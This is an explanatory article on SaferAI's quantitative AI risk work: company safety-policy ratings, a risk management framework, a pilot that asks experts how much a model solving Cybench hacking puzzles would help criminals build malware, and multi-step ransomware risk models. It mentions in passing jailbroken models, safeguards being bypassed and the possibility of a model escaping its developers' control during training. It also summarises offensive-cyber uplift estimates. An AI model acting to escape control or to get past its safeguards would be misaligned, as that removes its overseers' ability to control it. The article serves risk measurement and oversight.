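# Otter Quarks and SaferAI's quantitative work on frontier AI risk

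## Rating company safety policies and proposing a framework, 2024 to early 2025

Otter Quarks is a researcher who works on quantifying the risks of advanced AI. They have published as a member of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management and develops methods for measuring AI risk. Siméon Campos founded the organization. Its main funders in 2024 were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). Quarks is the fifth of six authors on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which set out SaferAI's framework in February 2025.

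The work depends on distinguishing capability, harm and risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A harm is damage in the world, such as a hospital losing its records to extortionists. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) favor the definition of risk in the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is the probability of harm to people together with its severity. The risk from a capability depends partly on how many people would misuse it and how good defenses are, so a modest capability can carry more risk than a strong one. Companies can test capabilities directly, but to estimate risk from the results they need a risk model, a chain of steps from the capability to the harm with a number attached to each step.

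### The first ratings and the faults they exposed

AI companies began publishing safety policies in 2023, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". In them, a company typically names the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will have ready when a model reaches them. The evaluation organization METR introduced the idea, and the first policy appeared in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers promised to publish one.

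SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, scoring six companies from 0 (no risk management) to 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labeled "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and Elon Musk's xAI got 0 because, Campos told Chow, it had published almost nothing on the subject. The researchers used each company's public documents to assess its red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws), threat modeling and safeguards. They did no red teaming of their own, and TIME corrected its story on this point. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings, saying that companies should not "grade their own homework". The TIME article includes no reply from any of the six companies.

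A reader of *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the post in which SaferAI explained the ratings, objected to the choice of which developers to rate. The reader wrote that if large companies behave well but open-source developers catch up a few years later, the same harms are only delayed. This is a fair point about the limits of any company rating, but it doesn't address whether the companies' own policies were sound.

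SaferAI argued that the companies' safety policies had three basic faults. No company had defined a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. None assessed risk quantitatively, or even semi-quantitatively, and none had a systematic way of identifying risks. SaferAI considered the missing tolerance the most serious fault, and the post illustrates why with an argument its staff had often encountered. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people. Another puts the chance of that attack at about 5% and thinks this is acceptable, since inaction carries risks too. On those figures the expected toll is at least 50,000 deaths, and the two are now arguing about how much risk to accept rather than what the model can do. A company that announces "these safeguards suffice for this capability" has already decided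 how much risk to accept, but outsiders can't see or dispute that decision.

### The framework of February 2025

Campos and colleagues based their proposed framework on practices in aviation, nuclear power and finance. It has four components. *Risk identification* involves taking known risks from the literature, searching for unknown ones and modeling both. *Risk analysis and evaluation* involves setting a risk tolerance and turning it into measurable thresholds. *Risk treatment* involves putting safeguards in place and checking that they work. *Risk governance* determines who makes decisions and who oversees the decision-makers.

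To identify risks, developers start from published lists and may drop a risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply. Internal and outside testers then probe the model without a fixed list of dangers. As an example of what this testing might find, the paper gives a long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once. A model that never learned dangerous biology in training could still help a user who pastes in the relevant papers, and a risk model based only on training data would leave this out. For risk modeling, the paper points to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers combine event trees, which trace the consequences of a failure, with fault trees, which work back from an accident to its possible causes.

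The next step in the paper's framework is to set a risk tolerance, preferably as a figure for probability times severity per unit of time. The paper's template is a chance of less than X% per year of Y million dollars in damage, which is not strictly the same measure. A 1% chance of losing $500 million has the same product as a certain loss of $5 million, but a ceiling on the chance of a $500 million loss can rule out the first and ignore the second. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. The paper's example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

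The model here is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Aviation's limit applies to each hour of flight, so it means the same thing for every airline, but the AI example's yearly limit of 10% could cover one model, one company or the whole industry. If twelve companies each reached a 10% limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 72%. The paper defines the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which implies that someone has to divide it among developers. It describes how a single developer might allocate a risk "budget" across different capabilities, but no developer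 can set its rivals' shares of the total.

A risk tolerance is too abstract to guide daily work, so developers translate it into two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works, for example by counting the conversations per month that get past the model's refusals. If the model reaches a certain KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach a corresponding KCI threshold.

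In notation that is not the paper's, let *k* be the capability that the KRI measures, *c* the strength of the safeguards that the KCI measures, and *R*(*k*, *c*) the yearly risk that remains. *R* rises with *k* and falls with *c*. The developer must keep *R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*, where *T* is the tolerance. Fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third:

- With *T* and *k* fixed, the inequality gives the weakest safeguards that will do.
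- With *T* and *c* fixed, it gives the most capable model that the developer may have.
- With *k* and *c* fixed, *R*(*k*, *c*) is the risk the developer is running, and so the lowest tolerance it could honestly declare.

The last case describes the companies SaferAI had rated, which chose capability thresholds and safeguards without stating a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues expect the second case to matter most in practice. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can still vary.

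Their worked example, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) at security level 3 on a published scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The framework depends on the function *R*, which the paper does not supply. It suggests asking experts, for instance, which task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. SaferAI first tried to translate benchmark results into risk in this way in a pilot study the following month, and built full risk models of cyberattack in December 2025.

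The paper distinguishes containment KCIs, which protect the model from theft, from deployment KCIs, which limit misuse by customers. The Cybench example covers only theft. Past some level of capability, the paper also calls for "assurance processes", which provide positive evidence that a model capable of harm will not cause it. The paper concedes that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees for large language models.

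If a developer cannot reach the required KCI threshold, it must stop development until it can. This rule could hurt developers commercially more than any other, and the framework's proposals on timing seem designed to make it easier to bear. Developers can do most of the work before the final training run: model the risks, set the tolerance, pair the thresholds, and use scaling laws (regularities that link computing power to performance) to predict which thresholds the new model will cross. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and a team that starts early faces less pressure to cut corners before a release date. During training, developers still have to measure the KRIs, because predictions from scaling laws can fail, and search for unforeseen risks. Unlike an aircraft, which endangers nobody until it flies, a model could be dangerous during training if it escaped its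 developers' control.

The framework's governance structure is largely borrowed from banks and listed companies. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager who is accountable for it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but must not own any risks. The board oversees senior management and has an audit or risk committee. Internal auditors report to that committee rather than to the managers whose work they inspect, and external auditors add technical expertise that the internal team may lack.

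### Later ratings against the framework

SaferAI then based the second edition of its ratings, in July 2025, on the framework, using 65 criteria and a percentage scale. Anthropic led with 35%, and Meta rose to 22% from 14% the year before, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Anthropic had scored 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, in the first edition, but the lower score does not prove a decline because the two editions assessed different material. The first counted all public documents, including research papers, and left out internal governance, while the second counted only the safety frameworks.

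Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The paper's 2026 revision has the latest scores, which cover twelve companies. For each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework does not address it, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate detail, 75% for substantial detail, and 90% or 100% for work close to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The four components count equally.

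| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
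| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

SaferAI produced the ratings, and any contribution by Quarks is undocumented. Quarks is not one of the methodology paper's six authors, and the paper names them only as a co-author of the framework.

Most of the faults of 2024 remained. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but neither said what probability of such an event it would accept. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown risks. None scored above 50% on the halting rule.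 Most had no executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

A low score means at least that a company has promised little in public. The company may do more in private than it has promised, or it may do less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its framework had led people to expect. Companies also earn credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that others can disagree. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

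Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives two scores, 54% and 51%, for a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The gap comes from two different values for the best achievable score on risk analysis, 39% and 28%. The lower value is OpenAI's own score, so 54% looks right. The drop in xAI's score for setting a risk tolerance is harder to explain. It was 57% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July 2025 score sheet that uses SaferAI's numbering of the criteria, and 13% in the later paper. xAI replaced its framework in between, but the changes that Stelling and colleagues tabulate concern outside testing and looser wording, so part of the drop may be due to the scorers.

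Like SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but it placed Google DeepMind above Meta, both overall and for safety frameworks alone. SaferAI had Meta one point ahead because of its explicit commitments to risk modeling and monitoring. Small differences in these scores mean little. The finding that the best companies meet about a third of the standard is more reliable, though the standard is SaferAI's own and the authors call it aspirational.

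### Who sets the tolerance, and can anyone measure it?

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as happens in aviation. Until they do, developers should set their own, consult the public, and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. The weakness of this interim plan is that the company that profits from a model decides how much danger everyone else will bear. SaferAI responds that companies already decide this, and that publishing a number at least lets critics challenge it. Few companies have adopted the plan so far, and across twelve frameworks, no company documents a process for choosing its tolerance.

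The halting rule has met more direct resistance. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic's policy originally committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues, who had scored the previous version, credit Anthropic for explaining its reasons at length. They also report the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, since a finding of danger would oblige it to stop.

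GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives reasons to doubt that the probabilities can be known at all. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and there is little evidence about them. It is easier to ask whether a model adds risk compared with what competitors already offer. Several companies now reason this way, but a relative standard sets no minimum level of safety, so if one developer lowers its safeguards, the benchmark falls for the rest.

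Absolute risk numbers are hard to verify. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of some disaster is below 1%. Confirming this from the record alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 300 years without the disaster, in a field where models change every few months. The estimate therefore has to come from a risk model, whose steps people can study separately. Campos and colleagues admit that such risk models barely existed when they wrote. Researchers lacked a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm in the real world, and they had no method for rigorously showing that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance, which the framework requires.

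In a paper that first appeared in February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus and described methods for anticipating misuse as immature. One reason they give is that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it, so even *k* is not a fixed property of the model. Henry Papadatos, joint lead author of the framework, also co-wrote the paper, so it is partly self-criticism. In September 2026 SaferAI published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed what rigorous risk modeling should look like. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew an agenda of open questions from the workshop in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

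SaferAI answers the doubters with the example of nuclear power. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* concedes that the first probabilistic estimates of reactor accidents were poor, but argues that producing them forced experts to publish their methods, and that outside criticism then improved both the estimates and the reactors. This is a good argument for making estimates, but a weaker one for letting a company proceed because an early estimate came out below its limit.

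European rules have so far not required companies to quantify AI risk. Companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models by signing the July 2025 Code of Practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, some of them similar to SaferAI's, as Stelling and colleagues note. On risk modeling, the Code commits them to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, to model these with methods that are at least state of the art, and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a rating such as "low" can still comply.

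## The March 2025 pilot: from a hacking benchmark to a probability

SaferAI's March 2025 pilot study used one step of a cyberattack to try out the framework's suggestion of asking experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware with the help of a language model of a given ability. Quarks is the third of the paper's five authors. The others are Malcolm Murray, Henry Papadatos, Pierre-François Gimenez of the French research institute Inria, and Siméon Campos.

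The specialists thought that the models of the time raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could do every task in the benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The specialists had worked in two groups, which disagreed so sharply about strong models that the second range summarizes neither group's view well.

### One step of an attack

In the study's scenario, criminals use targeted phishing emails to get into the systems of an S&P 500 company. They install malware, spread through the network until they have administrator rights, and then steal data or money or demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues divided this into six components. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying all six gives the expected damage per year:

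expected damage = number of groups × attempts per group per year × P(phishing works) × P(malware works) × P(attackers reach their goal) × damage per successful attack

If the malware probability doubles and nothing else changes, the expected damage doubles. The pilot estimated only this probability. The authors chose it because creating malware is closely related to coding, which several benchmarks already measured.

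The authors told the experts to assume that the criminals could use the model, either because they had its weights or because they had jailbroken it (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). The estimates therefore describe the danger when safeguards have failed. If a model raised a criminal group's chance of success from 25% to 60%, but only half of the groups could use it, the average chance across all groups would be 42.5%.

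The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in another study by Murray and different co-authors. The paper cited that study as forthcoming, so readers could not check how the forecasters arrived at the number.

### Describing a model by the hardest puzzle it can solve

The authors used *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) to describe the model's ability. Its 40 tasks come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of hackers try to find and exploit a weakness in a purpose-built system to retrieve a secret string. A model passes a task only if it finds the string. The benchmark also gives each task's First Solve Time (FST), the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

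FST was a good predictor of how difficult a task was for models. Without hints, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved a task with an FST above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. A model that can solve a four-hour puzzle can therefore usually solve the shorter ones. This let Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical model by the hardest task it could solve, which is easier to picture than a score of 60%.

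They picked five tasks that were mainly offensive, had some connection to malware and covered a wide range of difficulty:

- *It Has Begun* (7 minutes) involves analyzing a malicious script and finding the parts of the secret string hidden in it.
- *Network Tools* (42 minutes) involves exploiting a memory error in a program written in Rust.
- *Unbreakable* (123 minutes) involves running a command in Python despite a filter that blocks most of the characters one would need.
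- *Just Another Pickle Jail* (244 minutes) involves breaking out of a restricted Python environment.
- *Frog WAF* (330 minutes) involves getting past a web firewall to run commands on the server behind it.

Four Cybench tasks have longer FSTs than Frog WAF, but the authors thought they were less relevant to malware. In the results, therefore, "saturating" Cybench means being able to solve Frog WAF.

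### The workshop

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, a modified version of the Delphi method. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts send in private estimates with their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise until they converge. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then discuss their differences and give a second private answer, and the facilitator combines the answers mathematically (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*). The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

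The pilot used a hurried version of the IDEA protocol. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants and allow about two weeks for the first round when experts work remotely. Murray and colleagues held a single two-hour online workshop with 15 minutes per task. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description of the puzzle and enter an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Murray and colleagues produced the descriptions with help from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of Cybench's creators checked them. Under IDEA, experts also normally give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, but the pilot's published data contain only one number per expert per round.

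The authors invited twenty people from think tanks, universities, research labs and government. Eleven accepted, but two later had to withdraw and another two left after the first hour. Of the seven who finished, the authors excluded two who had misunderstood the question, as conversations after the workshop confirmed. The appendix therefore has estimates from seven people for the first two tasks (the five remaining finishers and apparently the two who left early) but from only five for the last three. It doesn't appear to include the excluded estimates, so readers can't tell how much the exclusions mattered. Gimenez, one of the paper's authors, is also listed as a participant.

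### What the experts estimated

The authors split the experts into groups A and B, with colleagues from the same organization in different groups. Averaging the final estimates in the appendix gives these figures:

| Hardest task the model can solve | FST | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% | 7 |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% | 7 |
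| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% | 5 |

The 30–35% figure for "current" models applies to older systems such as OpenAI's o1, which could reliably solve most tasks with an FST of up to 32 minutes when the US and UK governments' AI institutes tested it in late 2024. That put these systems between the first two rows of the table. The bottom row is now the relevant one, because Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it attempted, in every trial.

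The estimates for strong models are the least solid. For Just Another Pickle Jail, the final answers were 60%, 55% and 60% in group A and 33% and 33% in group B. The overall mean is about 48%, at least six points from every expert's answer. For Frog WAF, the answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, all outside the published range of 40–65%. A standard 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from about 35% to 81%, and even that assumes the five opinions were independent, though the experts had talked to each other within their groups.

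If nothing else in the scenario changes, a model that can solve Frog WAF nearly triples the expected damage by group A's figures and increases it by about half by group B's, compared with the baseline.

The two groups' estimates were almost identical on the first task. On the second, they differed even before the groups discussed it. In the first round of private estimates, everyone in group A gave 35% or more and everyone in group B gave 30% or less. The members may have had different views from the start, or the earlier discussion may have influenced each group's estimates. Two groups are too few to tell. One member of group B did write, on the last task, that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was.

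The authors also fitted a smooth curve through the estimates, using a Bayesian method that gives less weight to tasks on which experts disagreed more. They present the curve as an illustration of the trend rather than a way to read off a probability for a given FST, which seems right given that the study had only five tasks and so few people.

### Problems with the procedure

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The experts saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, and some reported feeling a pull to raise their estimate each time. Presenting the tasks in random order would have removed this worry. Even so, two of the three remaining members of group A lowered their estimates for Unbreakable, whose FST is three times that of Network Tools. One of them thought the task more tedious than creative, and a third member suspected that its FST was misleading.

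The 25% baseline may itself have influenced the experts' estimates. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts tend to anchor on background figures, even irrelevant ones, and suggest withholding them until after the first round. Murray and colleagues gave the baseline at the start, which they more or less had to do to get estimates of uplift. Two experts settled on 25.5% for the easiest task, which looks more like a small addition to the baseline than an independent judgment. If the true baseline is much lower than 25%, many of the other estimates are probably too high as well.

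The question's wording was also vague. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and how good they were at using language models. It was unclear whether the model could solve the task every time or had solved it once, perhaps after several attempts. The question was about "creating malware", but the step in the scenario also includes deploying it. Some experts evidently considered deployment, because they discussed evading the company's defenses in their written reasons.

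The discussion sometimes helped. One expert in group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, a change so large that the first answer was probably a misreading. SaferAI's later *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) keeps the IDEA protocol but spreads the two rounds over a longer period and asks for a confidence interval with each estimate. Nine experts gave estimates in both rounds for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

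### The inference gap

More time and clearer wording might not have led the two groups to agree, because they disagreed about what solving a puzzle shows. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group A also thought the harder puzzles were nearly as complicated as real malware development. Group B saw the puzzles as isolated technical challenges, whereas real malware involves many connected problems at once. Group B added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work.

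These arguments are partly compatible. A weak criminal group could gain a great deal from a model that can build malware, even if solving puzzles is poor evidence that a model can do so. Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between an evaluation result and its real-world meaning as experts interpret it. They conclude that building more capture-the-flag puzzles won't close this gap. Harder puzzles would show more precisely which puzzles a model can solve, but both groups already took that as given.

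Two of the participants, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), make a broader version of this criticism in a position paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that capability tests don't measure whether criminals would adopt the tool, and give phishing as an example. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. One explanation they offer is that writing the emails was never the bottleneck. In SaferAI's scenario, adoption would mostly affect the number of groups and attempts, which the pilot did not estimate. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a benchmark score on its own, but a weaker objection to risk models, which can include adoption.

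Murray and colleagues propose three ways to narrow the gap. Researchers could study why experts disagree about a test's validity, combine tests with unrelated weaknesses, or design tests closer to the harm. Their main example of the last is an uplift study, which gives some participants access to AI and compares their results with those of participants without it. Such a study directly measures a difference that the workshop's experts had to guess.

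Experts' guesses about uplift can be far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial of whether language models help people carry out laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. The median forecast for participants with access to the models was 27%, and the result was 5%. This single trial in a different field favors the more cautious group B.

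Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) later ran a large cybersecurity trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave half of their 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to complete three attacks from start to finish. The differences in completion were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically skilled participants, which weakly supports group A's argument that less skilled attackers gain most. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial could hardly have detected a modest benefit there. The participants also used models from 2025, and half of those with access had requests refused, whereas the pilot concerned criminals who had already got past the safeguards. The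 trial therefore doesn't settle which group was right about a model that can solve Frog WAF.

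## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, December 2025

The pilot estimated the probability of one step of one attack. In December 2025 SaferAI published models of nine whole attacks, from the number of criminals who attempt them to the victim's repair costs. Quarks co-wrote all three papers that present the work. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. The paper argues that AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees because they train a model instead of designing its parts, and so have no blueprint to reason from.

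*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to cyberattacks. The methodology paper cites the cyber report under Steve Barrett's name, but the published version lists Malcolm Murray first and Quarks second among twenty authors.

SaferAI's nuclear precedent is WASH-1400, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that estimated the probability of reactor accidents by tracing chains of smaller failures. Critics attacked its figures, and the commission partly disowned it in January 1979. But the study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island that March began with a stuck valve, which the operators misread. SaferAI hopes its own first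 estimates, even if poor, will likewise point to the right weak spots. Unlike valves, however, criminals change their behavior when an attack becomes profitable.

### From 560 combinations to nine

The authors describe an attack by who carries it out, whom it targets and what method it uses. They grade attackers on the research organization RAND's scale, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top units of leading states). They started from published lists, which give 560 possible combinations. They kept those that were realistic and historically common, dropped near-duplicates, and consulted four cybersecurity experts on the final list.

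| | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: one amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then a diverted invoice payment |
| 2 | OC2: one to three people | Small organizations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| 3 | OC2: one to three people | Small and medium firms | Phishing for credentials to resell |
| 4 | OC3: about ten professionals | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Denial of service |
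| 5 | OC3: about ten professionals | Firms with 75–250 employees | Ransomware |
| 6 | OC3: about ten professionals | Large enterprises | Ransomware |
| 7 | OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electric utility | Sabotage |
| 8 | OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Multi-state electric utility | Sabotage |
| 9 | OC5: a top state unit | Defense contractor | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. The authors paired them to see whether AI lets the same attackers move on to larger and better-defended targets.

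They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine therefore partly results from this selection, and is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

### The baseline

Like the pilot's formula, each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per success to get the expected economic damage per year. The models break the probability of success into as many steps as the attack requires. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the steps, then

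P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given that". The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement (spreading through a network). The authors leave out a tactic if failing at it would not stop the attack. Some tactics offer alternative routes. If two independent routes work 50% and 40% of the time, and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%.

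The small-business ransomware model, which the authors publish in the most detail, shows how they arrive at a baseline. They start from about 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware that larger gangs supply. They assume that roughly 200 of these are groups of the right size, and that 40% of those groups target firms like the ones in the scenario. Of those, they assume that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both break in by the route the scenario describes. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

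Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. Initial access succeeds 60% of the time, execution 50%, privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) 70%, lateral movement 65% and the final encryption stage 80%. With four easier steps included, an attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time. A successful attempt costs the victim about $815,000 on average, four-fifths for recovery and the rest for ransom. Multiplying the four factors gives about $102 million a year.

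The authors checked this total against known ransom payments. If every affiliate earned as much per person as the groups in the model, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. But with 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate, each group in the model succeeds about 13 times a year, more than the three to six successes per affiliate that the authors' historical records suggest. Many affiliates are smaller than these ten-person groups, which may explain some of the gap.

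One outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches errors, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a reviewer who sees a finished estimate may still accept one that is moderately wrong.

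### Benchmark scores as inputs

To estimate uplift, experts estimate each risk factor, assuming attackers have a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The authors define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten, which removes one of the pilot's ambiguities. They considered two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards, and an AI system can be asked to find, exploit or repair them. They used the results for finding vulnerabilities, the hardest of the three tasks.

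In the ransomware model, the authors use BountyBench to inform their estimates for the number of groups, the number of attempts, initial access, execution and privilege escalation. They use Cybench for lateral movement, the encryption stage, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Some of these pairings are weak. The authors use Cybench for ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography puzzles, and they acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

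Cybench tasks have First Solve Times, but BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty. The researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, merged the lists with a points system, and checked part of the result with an expert. To place a real AI system on the scale, they add up the ranks of the tasks it solved and find how many tasks, counting from the easiest, give nearly the same total. The best system they knew of, OpenAI's o3 running in its Codex tool, had found five vulnerabilities, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treat o3 as able to find the 14 easiest vulnerabilities and none of the others. It had actually found only two of those 14, along with three harder ones.

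The choice of task to represent current AI also seems to contain a mistake. The human experts gave estimates for only five BountyBench tasks, so the authors used the hardest of the five that ranked within the first 14. They picked a flaw in the chat program LibreChat and gave its rank as 13, but their table of selected tasks ranks it 16th. With that rank, the rule would have picked the easiest of the five instead. If the table is right, the human estimates for "current" AI describe a more capable system than the scores justified. The authors had expected to underestimate current AI, because the public leaderboard lacked results for newer models.

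### From estimates to a distribution of risk

Following the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, along with their confidence that the truth lies within it. The authors fit a curve to these answers. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups they use a PERT distribution, whose mean is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

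where *a* and *b* are the ends of the range and *m* is the most likely value. With a range of 1 to 40 groups and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. Averages come out higher than best guesses whenever experts think a quantity is more likely to be far above their guess than far below it, so the $102 million, a product of single figures, is only a rough guide to the expected harm.

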